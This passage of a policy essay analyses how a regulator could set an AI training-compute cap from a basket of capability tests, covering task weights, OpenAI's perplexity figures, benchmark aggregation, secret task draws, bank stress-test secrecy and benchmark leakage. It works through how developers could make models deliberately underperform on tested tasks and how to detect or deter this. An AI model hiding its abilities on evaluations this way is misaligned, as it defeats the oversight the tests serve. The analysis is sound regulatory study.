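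A regulator can find some evidence of a developer's motives. A specialist is usually weak across an area, including on tasks the regulator never chose, and its products have the same weakness as the model it submits. It probably had the same priorities before the cap existed. Specialisation is a poor explanation if a developer does badly on the ten basket tasks but well on similar tasks outside the basket, or if the weakness appeared in the year the regulator announced the tasks. Mixed motives will remain hard to judge. A firm already thinking of dropping a line of work may drop it a little sooner because the cap rewards the decision, and its internal records may never mention the cap.

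## Choosing tasks a developer cannot afford to do badly on

A regulator can choose what to test even when it cannot judge a developer's motives. A developer benefits from holding back only if it gains more from a looser cap than it loses now by performing badly, and that loss depends largely on which tasks are tested. If its model programs badly, the developer loses customers and its own engineers lose a tool they use every day, but it loses almost nothing if the model fails a quiz on rare pathogens. The basket should therefore consist mainly of abilities that developers need, and tasks that nothing else depends on should count for little.

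### Weights that make suppression unprofitable

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the weight of each task. In the invented example used earlier, hiding the gain on three of ten equally weighted tasks was worth $300 million to a developer next year, or $270 million today. Suppose the value of a looser cap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the overrun factor. Hiding the gain on the whole basket would then be worth $1,000 million next year, and hiding it on one task would earn a share of that equal to the task's weight. The developer does its best on a task as long as the loss S from a low score exceeds this share, so the largest safe weight is

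w = S / (d × B)

where B is the value next year of hiding the gain on the whole basket and d is the value today of a dollar next year.

Suppose a low score costs the developer $200 million on each of five tasks that its customers care about, and $20 million on each of five that they ignore. With equal weights, suppressing the score on any one task earns $90 million, so the developer suppresses the five that customers ignore. The index reading falls from 3 to 3^0.5, or 1.73, which makes the cap 1.73 times too loose. Now suppose the regulator gives the important tasks a weight of 0.18 each and the others 0.02. Suppressing an important task then earns $162 million but costs $200 million, and suppressing a minor one earns $18 million but costs $20 million, so the developer does its best on all ten.

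Because the weights add up to one, this works only if the losses across the whole basket exceed d × B. In the example, the losses total $1,100 million and d × B is $900 million. If a looser cap were worth twice as much, no set of weights would deter suppression on every task. The losses may also overlap, since a company that has already lost its programming customers loses little more if its model is also bad at debugging. The regulator cannot observe S, but it can rank tasks by what customers pay for, and even a rough ranking would probably work better than equal weights.

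These weights favour commercially valuable abilities, which are not always the ones the cap is meant to restrain. The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that a developer loses little by being weak at hazardous biology, so a biology test would get a small weight. At a weight of 0.02, a tenfold gain on that test would raise the index by only 5%. That is tolerable in an index of general efficiency, but a regulator worried about biology needs a separate rule for it.

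The developer must also need the tested model itself to do well on the task. Developers increasingly use their own models for AI research, so a developer that trained its main model to be bad at it would slow itself down. But customers don't see this in-house work, so the developer could keep a strong model for its own researchers and submit a weak one without slowing its research. Programming is a safer choice because developers sell models that do it, and a regulator can buy access to the product and run the same test.

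### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

Pre-training performance seems to fit the rule very well, because developers build all their products on a pre-trained "base" model. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki made the case for his proposed perplexity limit, which Larsen had already analysed, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026). He also published OpenAI's scores, which companies normally keep secret.

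A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Log-perplexity is the average, over a whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

If a model gives the right token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at three successive steps, its log-perplexity is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or 1.03. Its perplexity is e^1.03, or 2.8, roughly as if it were choosing at random among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

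Developers compute the score on held-out data, which is text the model did not see in training. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times explained in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this set because OpenAI relies most on its scores to judge pre-training progress. He concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and that choosing the data is therefore a problem for any shared measure.

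The table gives his values and the abilities he associates with them. The third column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
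| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that later stages mostly draw them out. The benchmarks of the GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity has remained informative. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, which he attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He expects automation's share to grow, and thinks AI systems could produce rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

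He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and to stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to current monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate models near a limit and how to attack each other's safety arguments before a model is first used. The business news site PYMNTS pointed out that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

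Pachocki's limit would apply to the score itself. A regulator running an index would instead fix a score, say 0.91, and calculate the task's efficiency multiplier as it would for any other task.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different sets, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and matters only because new abilities have tended to appear as it fell. It leaves out gains made after pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows how low it can go, since code is never fully predictable, and as scores approach that unknown floor, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in ability.

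The unknown floor is a bigger problem for a limit on scores than for an index. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.5 and 58% if it is 0.65, so nobody can tell how large a step a limit of 0.70 would allow. An index compares the compute needed to reach one fixed score, so the regulator doesn't need to know how much an extra hundredth of a point matters.

Comparing companies is a problem for both, although Microsoft has shown that it can be done. Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman reported that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He considered the two scores directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. He added that companies with different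 tokenizers might need to report bits per byte and would need other test sets, since OpenAI had given Microsoft special access to its own.

The choice of tokenizer can change a model's log-perplexity by more than the progress the regulator is trying to detect. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code equally well, but one splits them into 300 tokens and the other into 270. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.90, the second has 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In bits per byte, both models score 0.39. A regulator should require that unit, because otherwise a developer could worsen its score by changing the tokenizer without making the model any worse.

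The same effect may distort OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the whole graph is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it as possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small.

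Two staff members at METR, which evaluates frontier models, welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits. Her colleague Tenobrus (an online name), writing in a personal capacity, doubted that it was exactly the right metric but preferred it to raw compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind note that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can predict text well and still repeat the errors in it. This matters less for an index, which needs only a consistent measure of efficiency, but it is a reason to include tasks with checkable answers.

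Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is less closely linked to ability than Pachocki suggests. Both improve over time, as almost everything in AI does, so it is unclear how far lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs in mathematics. He still wants every developer to publish its scores, even if they are comparable only within one company's models, because he cares most about the trend. Anthropic, which has said it prefers capability evaluations, had not published any perplexity scores by the end of November. Mowshowitz suspects that securities rules following its stock-market listing made disclosure risky until mid-December. A regulator with legal powers could obtain such scores confidentially.

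### How costly a false perplexity score would be

A developer that raised its perplexity by training a worse base model would severely harm everything it later built on that model, which is the strongest argument for including perplexity in the basket. But customers rarely buy a base model directly, so the developer could submit a different base model from the one behind its product. An earlier snapshot of the same training run would look genuine and score worse only because its training was incomplete. The developer could then suppress its score without harming its product. Perplexity therefore satisfies the selection rule only if the regulator can establish that the submitted model is the one the product on sale was built from.

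A developer that controls the test set can also manipulate the index. OpenAI controls the code that it tests on, which is fine for tracking its own research but unacceptable in an index that limits OpenAI. Because it knows exactly what that code looks like, it could raise its model's perplexity by leaving similar material out of the training data. This would weaken the product somewhat, but much less than a bad base model would. The regulator needs its own test text, drawn from several fields, so that a developer could raise perplexity only by making the model broadly worse.

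### The gains that perplexity misses

Even a perplexity score that nobody has manipulated measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On his reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same figures as evidence against a plateau. The two readings are compatible, since a long flat stretch can precede a steep improvement.

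Other measures rose greatly over the flat stretch. Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on its capability scale, a gain that would take about two years at the frontier's usual pace. It also fits a formula relating this scale to time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that a model can complete at a given success rate. By that formula, the time horizon grew almost fiftyfold between the two models.

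The efficiency multiplier can rise while the score stays flat. If OpenAI had matched GPT-4's perplexity in 2025 with a third of the compute, pre-training efficiency would have tripled with no change in the score. An index would capture that gain if the regulator knew the compute behind each score, but it would still miss all the gains developers made after pre-training.

Suppose efficiency triples in a year, with pre-training contributing a factor of 1.5 and post-training a factor of 2. An index based only on perplexity measures just the 1.5, so the regulator lowers a cap of 10^26 FLOP to 6.7×10^25 when it should be 3.3×10^25. The cap is then twice as high as it should be, even without manipulation. After three such years it is eight times too high, compared with 2.7 times in the earlier example of deliberate suppression on three tasks out of ten. The error could be larger. Epoch AI's best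 guess of 10x a year with post-training, compared with the standard 3x for pre-training alone, implies a cap 3.3 times too high after one year.

An index based only on perplexity would also give developers a reason to move researchers and computing power from pre-training to post-training, where their gains would never tighten the cap. This is legal and needs no deception, so a regulator could not punish it. The basket therefore needs tasks that test the model after post-training. Larsen's complaint that the measurement depends on the chosen benchmark applies to these tasks too, which is a reason to use many of them.

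### Joining many benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates continuously, combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. They assume that each model has a single capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A much more capable model scores close to 100%, and a much weaker one close to 0%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

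The method does not require every model to take every test, because two models with no test in common can be compared through other models that link them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. To anchor the scale, they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

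A single overall score doesn't show where a specialized model is weak, but the residuals, the differences between its expected and actual scores on each benchmark, do. Claude models do better than the method predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on work that combines text and images. Deliberately suppressing a model's performance on a task would leave the same kind of residual as specializing in other tasks, so a regulator can use residuals to decide what to investigate but not to determine why a model is weak.

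The method does not protect against a developer deliberately lowering its model's scores. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.5 takes ten tests, each with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Without manipulation, it scores 73% on each. If the developer makes it score 27% on three of them, as a model with a capability of 1.5 would, the average drops to 59% and the single capability that best fits the results is 2.19. At that capability, the predicted score on every test is 59%, so the three suppressed scores are 32 points below the prediction and the other seven are 14 points above it.

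A loss of 0.31 units outweighs a 3x gain in efficiency, which is worth only about 0.19 units by the rough conversion used earlier. The developer would therefore appear to have become less efficient, and the reading would be 1. The cap would stay where it was, three times too loose, although seven of the ten results were honest. A regulator could limit the damage by raising any score below what base-year models achieved with the same compute to that level. The reading in this example would then be about 2.1.

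Missing results create a second weakness. Ho and colleagues leave out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which is sensible in research because a model with so few scores is hard to place. Under a cap, though, a developer could keep its most efficient model out of the data by allowing few tests. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require results on every task in the basket.

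### The AI Futures Project's proposal

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes using such an index in regulation. It describes several ways for the United States to slow its leading companies. One would require them to spend a minimum share of their computing power, for example 70%, on serving outside customers, and another share, for example 25%, on safety research whose results they publish. The government would measure the capabilities of the best models, including internal ones, and adjust the minimums accordingly. The group suggests a unified measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, possibly focused on risky abilities such as automating AI research, and ideally with some private benchmarks to make it harder to game.

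Like an effective-compute index, this uses a measured score to change a legal limit on compute. The group recognises that it creates the same incentive, since companies might make their models underperform on tests of AI research to avoid stricter minimums. It thinks regulators could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on such tasks, which may bring out a hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the companies' research for training meant to lower scores. It offers no evidence of how reliably these methods would work. The proposal also adjusts for capability and not for efficiency, so a regulator would need to add data on compute before using its scores to lower a training cap.

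Private benchmarks help because a developer cannot train a model to do badly on a test the developer has never seen, but the developer can still submit a weaker model. Focusing the tasks on AI research would make the index more relevant to the dangers that worry the group, but it would test an ability that is easy to hide.

### Averages, best results and single scores

The regulator can't simply average raw scores, because equal steps in a score don't represent equal steps in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the "y" is the vertical axis of a graph), argues that benchmarks can usually rank two models but can't show how many times better one is. A rise from 80% to 90% may reflect a much larger gain in ability on one test than on another. Efficiency multipliers avoid this problem, since needing half the compute means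 the same thing on every task, but the regulator still has to choose how to combine them.

The table compares four rules for a single developer with a basket of ten equally weighted tasks and a true gain of 3x. In the second column, the developer hides the whole year's gain on three tasks. In the third, it scores far below its base-year level on those tasks, as in the example above. In the last column, the developer suppresses nothing, but its gains are uneven, with 2x on six tasks, 4x on three and 10x on one.

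| Rule for combining tasks | Reading when three tasks hide the year's gain | Reading when three tasks fail badly | Reading for an honest but uneven basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.9 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest multiplier in the basket | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Single fitted capability, uncorrected | 2.1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The geometric mean loses the same amount in both cases of suppression because no multiplier can fall below 1. The highest multiplier is the hardest to suppress because a developer must hold back on every task, but when no results are manipulated, it lets one unusual result cut the cap 3.5 times further than the mean would. The median withstands suppression on up to four of the ten tasks but fails completely at six. It also ignores large gains on a minority of tasks, which may be the ones that matter most. The single fitted capability is the easiest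 to lower, and its lowest reading comes from the results that look strangest.

Of these measures, the geometric mean over tasks is the best for the official reading, if the regulator counts only the best developer's result on each task. Weighting tasks by how much a low score would hurt the developer then reduces the remaining suppression. The fitted capability is more useful for its residuals than as a reading.

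The regulator should probably leave perplexity out of this mean. Suppose the year's true gain is 3x, finished-model tasks show all of it, and pre-training contributed only 1.5x. If perplexity has a weight of 0.2, the reading is 3^0.8 × 1.5^0.2, or 2.6, and the cap is 15% too loose even if every developer is honest. Perplexity works better as a minimum. Post-training methods from the base year remain available, so total efficiency should rise at least as much as pre-training efficiency does, and the regulator can use the higher of the task mean and the perplexity multiplier. If developers suppressed all ten tasks, the reading would then be 1.5 instead of 1, and the cap would be too loose by a factor of two instead of three.

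## Keeping the tasks secret

Weights make it more expensive for a developer to suppress a task it knows is in the basket. A regulator can also keep developers from finding out which tasks count.

### Drawing the basket from a larger pool

Suppose a regulator publishes a pool of 500 tasks and each year uses 50 of them, equally weighted, as the basket. A developer that knows which 50 will be used needs to suppress only 15 to hide the gain on 30% of the basket. At a true gain of 3x, the reading falls to 2.16 and the cap is 1.39 times too loose, as in the earlier example. If the regulator instead draws the 50 at random and keeps them secret, suppressing 15 of the 500 hides the gain on only 3% of the basket on average, and the cap is about 3% too loose. To get the original effect on average, the developer must suppress 150 tasks. Even then the effect is uncertain, because the draw will usually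 contain between 9 and 21 of the suppressed tasks, which would make the cap between 1.22 and 1.59 times too loose.

If the regulator scored all 500 tasks, the developer would also have to suppress 150 of them, even without secrecy. But each multiplier may require tests of several models, and a secret draw gives the regulator most of the protection of a large basket with a tenth of the testing.

If every developer must hand over its model before the regulator draws the tasks, the regulator can hold the draw in public, because developers can no longer change their models. But the regulator must keep a copy of each model or have another way to confirm that the model it tests is the one the developer handed over.

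The main weakness is that the task pool is published. A developer could train its model to recognise 150 of the 500 questions and fail them, while still answering customers' similar questions normally. Suppressing 150 tasks might then cost the developer little more than suppressing 15. Held-back tasks, which no developer has seen, prevent this. A developer that doesn't know the questions has to weaken its model at a whole kind of work, such as organic chemistry or debugging, and customers may notice. Held-back tasks don't, however, stop a developer from submitting a weaker model.

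### The error from a smaller sample

A sample of 50 tasks may not represent the pool, because some tasks improve much faster than others. Suppose the natural logarithms of the gains have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is an assumed figure. If the typical gain is 3x, about two-thirds of the tasks then have gains between 1.6x and 5.5x. The standard error of an average over 50 tasks is

0.6 / √50 = 0.085

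In about 95 draws out of 100, the average will be within 1.96 standard errors, or 0.166, of the average for the whole pool. Converting that range back from logarithms shows that the reading can be up to 15% too low or 18% too high. If the true gain is 3x, a test without manipulation could give any reading from 2.5x to 3.5x. The lowest reading would make the cap 18% too loose, and the highest would make it 15% too tight.

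This error is smaller than the 39% error that a developer could cause by suppressing 15 known tasks, and it doesn't consistently favour anyone. But if each task keeps its own pace for three years, the standard deviation of the logarithms triples to 1.8 and the standard error rises to 0.25. The reading could then be 39% too low or 65% too high.

Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks. Dividing the pool into fields such as programming, mathematics and medicine, and drawing a fixed number of tasks from each, can reduce the error without adding tasks. If half of the variance comes from differences between fields, the standard error for one year falls from 0.085 to 0.06, and the likely error falls to about 12%.

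### When to announce a test

Teachers face a similar choice between telling students what an exam will cover and keeping them guessing. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this choice to policing a road. Suppose the police can patrol only G of the road's Z miles, and they fine anyone they catch speeding an amount K. If they announce where they are, a driver who gains less than K by speeding slows down on the patrolled miles and speeds on the rest. If they keep their positions secret, the driver faces an expected fine of K × G / Z on every mile, and obeys the limit on the whole road if that fine exceeds the gain from speeding, or speeds on the whole road if it doesn't.

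Suppose a 100-mile road has 10 patrols, and a driver gains $30 on each mile by speeding. If the fine is $200 and the patrols' locations are secret, the expected fine is $20 a mile, so the driver speeds the whole way. Announcing the locations would make 10 miles safe. If the fine is $400, the expected fine under secrecy is $40 a mile, which makes the whole road safe, while announced patrols still protect only 10 miles. The police therefore do better to concentrate the threat of a fine on a few announced miles when it is too weak to deter speeding on the whole road.

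In a school, the miles correspond to the topics a student could learn, and the patrols to the questions on the exam. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires, because otherwise the chance of any one topic coming up might be too small for them to study at all. A vaguer standard gives more able students better incentives.

This argument reverses for a developer that wants a low score. The costly action is then suppressing performance, and the regulator wants none of that on any task, so it has no reason to concentrate the incentive on a few. With the invented sums used earlier, hiding the gain on the whole basket is worth $900 million to a developer today. If the regulator announces a basket of 50 equal tasks, suppressing performance on one of them earns the developer $18 million. If it secretly draws the 50 from a pool of 500, suppressing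 performance on one task in the pool earns $1.8 million on average.

| Cost to the developer of a low score on one task | Reading if the basket is announced | Reading if the draw is secret |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| $5 million | 1 | 3 |
| $25 million | 3 | 3 |

Secrecy matters in the middle row, and it never makes the reading worse. Let F(x) be the share of tasks on which a low score costs the developer less than x. The developer suppresses a share F($18 million) of an announced basket. Under a secret draw it suppresses a share F($1.8 million) of the pool, and on average the same share of the basket, which can't be larger than F($18 million). Secrecy can backfire on Lazear's police because they care about every mile of the road, but the regulator only needs honest results on the tasks it scores.

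The case for secrecy assumes that the burden of suppressing performance adds up task by task. If one decision about training data lowers performance on 150 related tasks at once, the total burden may be small, and secrecy would then help much less.

Lazear's original argument still applies when the regulator decides which results to investigate. Suppose a developer gains a net $10 million for each task it suppresses, and the regulator can investigate 5 of the 50 tasks and always detects suppression in those it investigates. If the penalty is $50 million per task, the expected penalty under secrecy is $5 million, so the developer suppresses all 50. If the regulator announces the 5 tasks, the developer suppresses only the other 45. If the penalty is $200 million, the expected penalty under secrecy is $20 million, so the developer suppresses none. A regulator with weak penalties should therefore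 announce which tasks it will investigate, and one with strong penalties should keep them secret.

### Secret models in bank stress tests

Bank regulation offers an example of a secret test that determines a legal limit. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to project how much capital the largest banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital each bank must hold. For years it described these models only in broad terms. From 2019, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), it gave more detail on certain equations and showed how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal them fully. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas that the test measured poorly.

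Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, worked out when this secrecy is justified. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate from its own model. In one example, the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky asset pays $2 in normal times and less than $1 in a crisis. A crisis has a 10% chance of happening and causes society a loss of $8.50 if the bank holds the risky asset. The bank gains at least 80 cents on average by choosing the risky asset, even though it does worse in a crisis. Society gains on average only if the risky asset would be worth at least 50 cents in a crisis.

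If the regulator reveals its estimate and the estimate is high enough to pass, the bank buys the asset even when it knows that the true value is low. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider the chance of failing. Let q be the probability that it passes, u its gain if it does, and c its cost of failing. It buys the asset only if q × u exceeds (1 − q) × c, or

q > c / (u + c)

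A bank that would lose three times as much by failing as it would gain by passing needs a 75% chance of passing to break even on average. This deters it from buying bad assets, but also from buying some good ones.

Leitner and Williams show that if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure, since an easier test brings back the good investments. Full disclosure is better if banks differ greatly and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them, because a mark low enough for the cautious banks encourages the reckless ones. The published version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), finds that revealing only part of the estimate, such as whether it is above a certain level, can be best when banks have a high appetite for risk or lose little from a capital shortfall.

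Secrecy would probably hurt a developer under a compute cap less than it hurts a bank. The bank has to choose its assets before it learns how the regulator values them, but the developer only needs to know the size of its next cap. The regulator can announce the cap months before it takes effect without revealing any tasks. The developer would still face some uncertainty, because companies order chips well in advance and sampling error alone can move the cap by 15% or more.

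The danger of disclosure carries over more directly. A bank that sees a lenient estimate knows which risks the test will miss. Similarly, a developer that learns the basket contains no medical tasks knows that efficiency gains in medicine will never tighten its cap, and it can move its research there.

### The banks' lawsuit

In December 2024 business associations including the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio (Bank Policy Institute, 2024). They argued that its "black-box" stress-testing regime violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*). Banking Dive reported that a day before the lawsuit, the Fed announced plans to disclose its models and scenarios and invite public comment on them.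 In March 2025 the groups asked the court for a judgment, and in May it put the case on hold while the Fed rewrote its rules. Both sides later asked for more time, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Court Extends Stay in Lawsuit Challenging Stress Testing*.

The Fed published its proposals in October 2025. It would release each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, as well as the alternatives it had considered, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement that the Board had committed to more transparency "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025). She also argued that capital requirements should face public scrutiny.

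Some people objected that the banks would use the information to lower their capital requirements, a concern Volkova mentioned in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* when the proposals came out. But one argument for disclosure doesn't depend on fairness to banks. Kupiec points out in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders can't check the accuracy of confidential models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models can misallocate bank resources at great cost.

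The banks largely got what they wanted. On 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to adopt the reforms (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now ask for comment on its models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. The associations dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*), so the case ended without a ruling on whether a regulator may use a secret test to set a legal limit. The effect of disclosure on the banks' behaviour is also unknown. The Federal Reserve (2026) froze capital buffers at their current levels until 2027, when it can calculate new ones from models that reflect public comments.

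The banks have already begun using their new influence. 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports that the associations have suggested changes to how the Fed models income from credit cards, investment banking and wealth management. Those changes may well make the models more accurate, but a bank has little reason to suggest a correction that would raise its own requirements.

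The two-year average would be a mistake in an effective-compute index. Averaging smooths a bank's results, which may go up or down from one year to the next, but efficiency keeps rising, so its average is always out of date. If the true gain since the base year is 3x after one year and 9x after two, the geometric mean of the two readings is 5.2x, and the cap is 1.7 times too loose.

### How secret tasks leak

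Someone who tests a model usually sends each question to the developer's own servers, where the developer can read it. A held-back task therefore stops being secret from that developer the first time the regulator uses it this way. The developer could store the question and train its next model to fail it, or recognise the regulator's account and answer from a weaker model. A contract can forbid both, but the regulator can't see from outside whether the developer is complying.

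Running the model on the regulator's machines, without an internet connection, is safer. Developers will object that a thief could then steal the model's weights, which are among their most valuable property. As a compromise, the regulator could run the test in the developer's building on computers it has sealed. This protects the weights, but the regulator must be sure that nobody can read the questions from those computers afterwards.

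Scores can also reveal the tasks. A developer allowed to submit many models could submit two that differ only in chemistry ability. If the reading changes, chemistry is in the basket, and the size of the change shows its weight. Suppressing a field with a weight of 0.1 lowers a reading of 3 to 2.7, which is easy to see. The regulator should therefore allow only one submission a year and avoid publishing results task by task until it retires the tasks.

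FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built and OpenAI paid for, shows how much a developer may know about a test that looks secret. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model on FrontierMath, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

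Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, replying to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. He admitted that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with its contributors. Epoch AI now describes a set of 338 problems, twelve of which are public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

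The holdout set is a reasonable protection against inflated scores, since a company can't train its model on solutions it has never seen. But it does almost nothing to stop a developer from deliberately lowering its scores, because failing a problem on purpose only requires recognising the question, and OpenAI receives all of the questions. If FrontierMath were part of an index, OpenAI could identify every commissioned task while its competitors could not. Counting the best result on each task would limit the harm only if an honest competitor were about as efficient as OpenAI.

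ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, separates its tasks by who may see them. For ARC-AGI-2, it published 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks. A second set of 120 is called semi-private because ARC Prize uses it to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and a developer could keep the questions. A third set of 120 is fully private. ARC Prize uses it in a public competition where entrants' programs run without internet access, so the questions never reach an outside company.

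An index for a compute cap needs the third arrangement, because the developers who could keep the questions are the ones the cap restricts. Commercial developers don't submit their best models to the offline competition, so the best-protected tasks don't measure the models that matter most for a cap. A regulator would need legal power to make developers submit those models, and enough computing power to run them. If it has to test through the developers' servers, it should assume that they know every task after one use, and it will need new tasks each year.

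### The right to contest a secret test

A developer whose cap has just fallen may reasonably ask to see the tasks. Bowman complained that the Fed's stress tests lacked "any meaningful appeals process", and a court might object to a secret basket for the same reason. A regulator also cannot simply assure developers that its tasks are sound. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, well after companies had begun reporting scores on them.

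Developers, however, would find only some of the errors. If a task's answer key is wrong, models that solve the task correctly get no credit. The multiplier may then be too low, which loosens the cap, so developers have no reason to complain. They will challenge only the tasks that make the reading too high. If the regulator corrected only the errors they reported, the index would drift downwards even though each correction was justified. Someone who doesn't benefit from a loose cap must look for the other errors.

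A single flawed task also has little effect. Suppose one of 50 tasks shows a gain of 10x when the true figure is 3x. The reading rises from 3 to 3.07, making the cap 2.4% too tight. It would take seven such errors, all in the same direction, to match the likely sampling error. A developer would gain little from correcting one task but learn a great deal from seeing all 50. The regulator can therefore keep the tasks secret from developers during the year and still give them a fair way to object.

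The regulator can publish much of the method from the start, including the formula, the scoring rules, the weights of broad fields and a few sample tasks. Leitner and Williams warn that sample portfolios can encourage many banks to buy the same assets, because banks know how the regulator will value those assets. Sample tasks could similarly show developers which kinds of work to weaken their models on, so the samples should cover every field.

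The regulator can also prove that it didn't choose tasks to get the result it wanted. Before testing, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the task file, a short code that anyone can compute from the file but that doesn't reveal its contents. When the regulator later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the tasks haven't changed. If it draws the tasks from a public pool, it can instead publish a hash of the random number that determined the draw and reveal the number later.

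For disputes that can't wait, the regulator needs outside reviewers who are allowed to see the tasks. They would need security clearance, be legally bound to secrecy, and have no financial ties to any developer. When a developer objects, they would examine the questions, the answer keys and the model's responses, and drop any task they found faulty. They would recalculate the reading and publish the new figure with general reasons for it. They should also check a random selection of tasks that nobody has challenged, to catch errors that loosen the cap.

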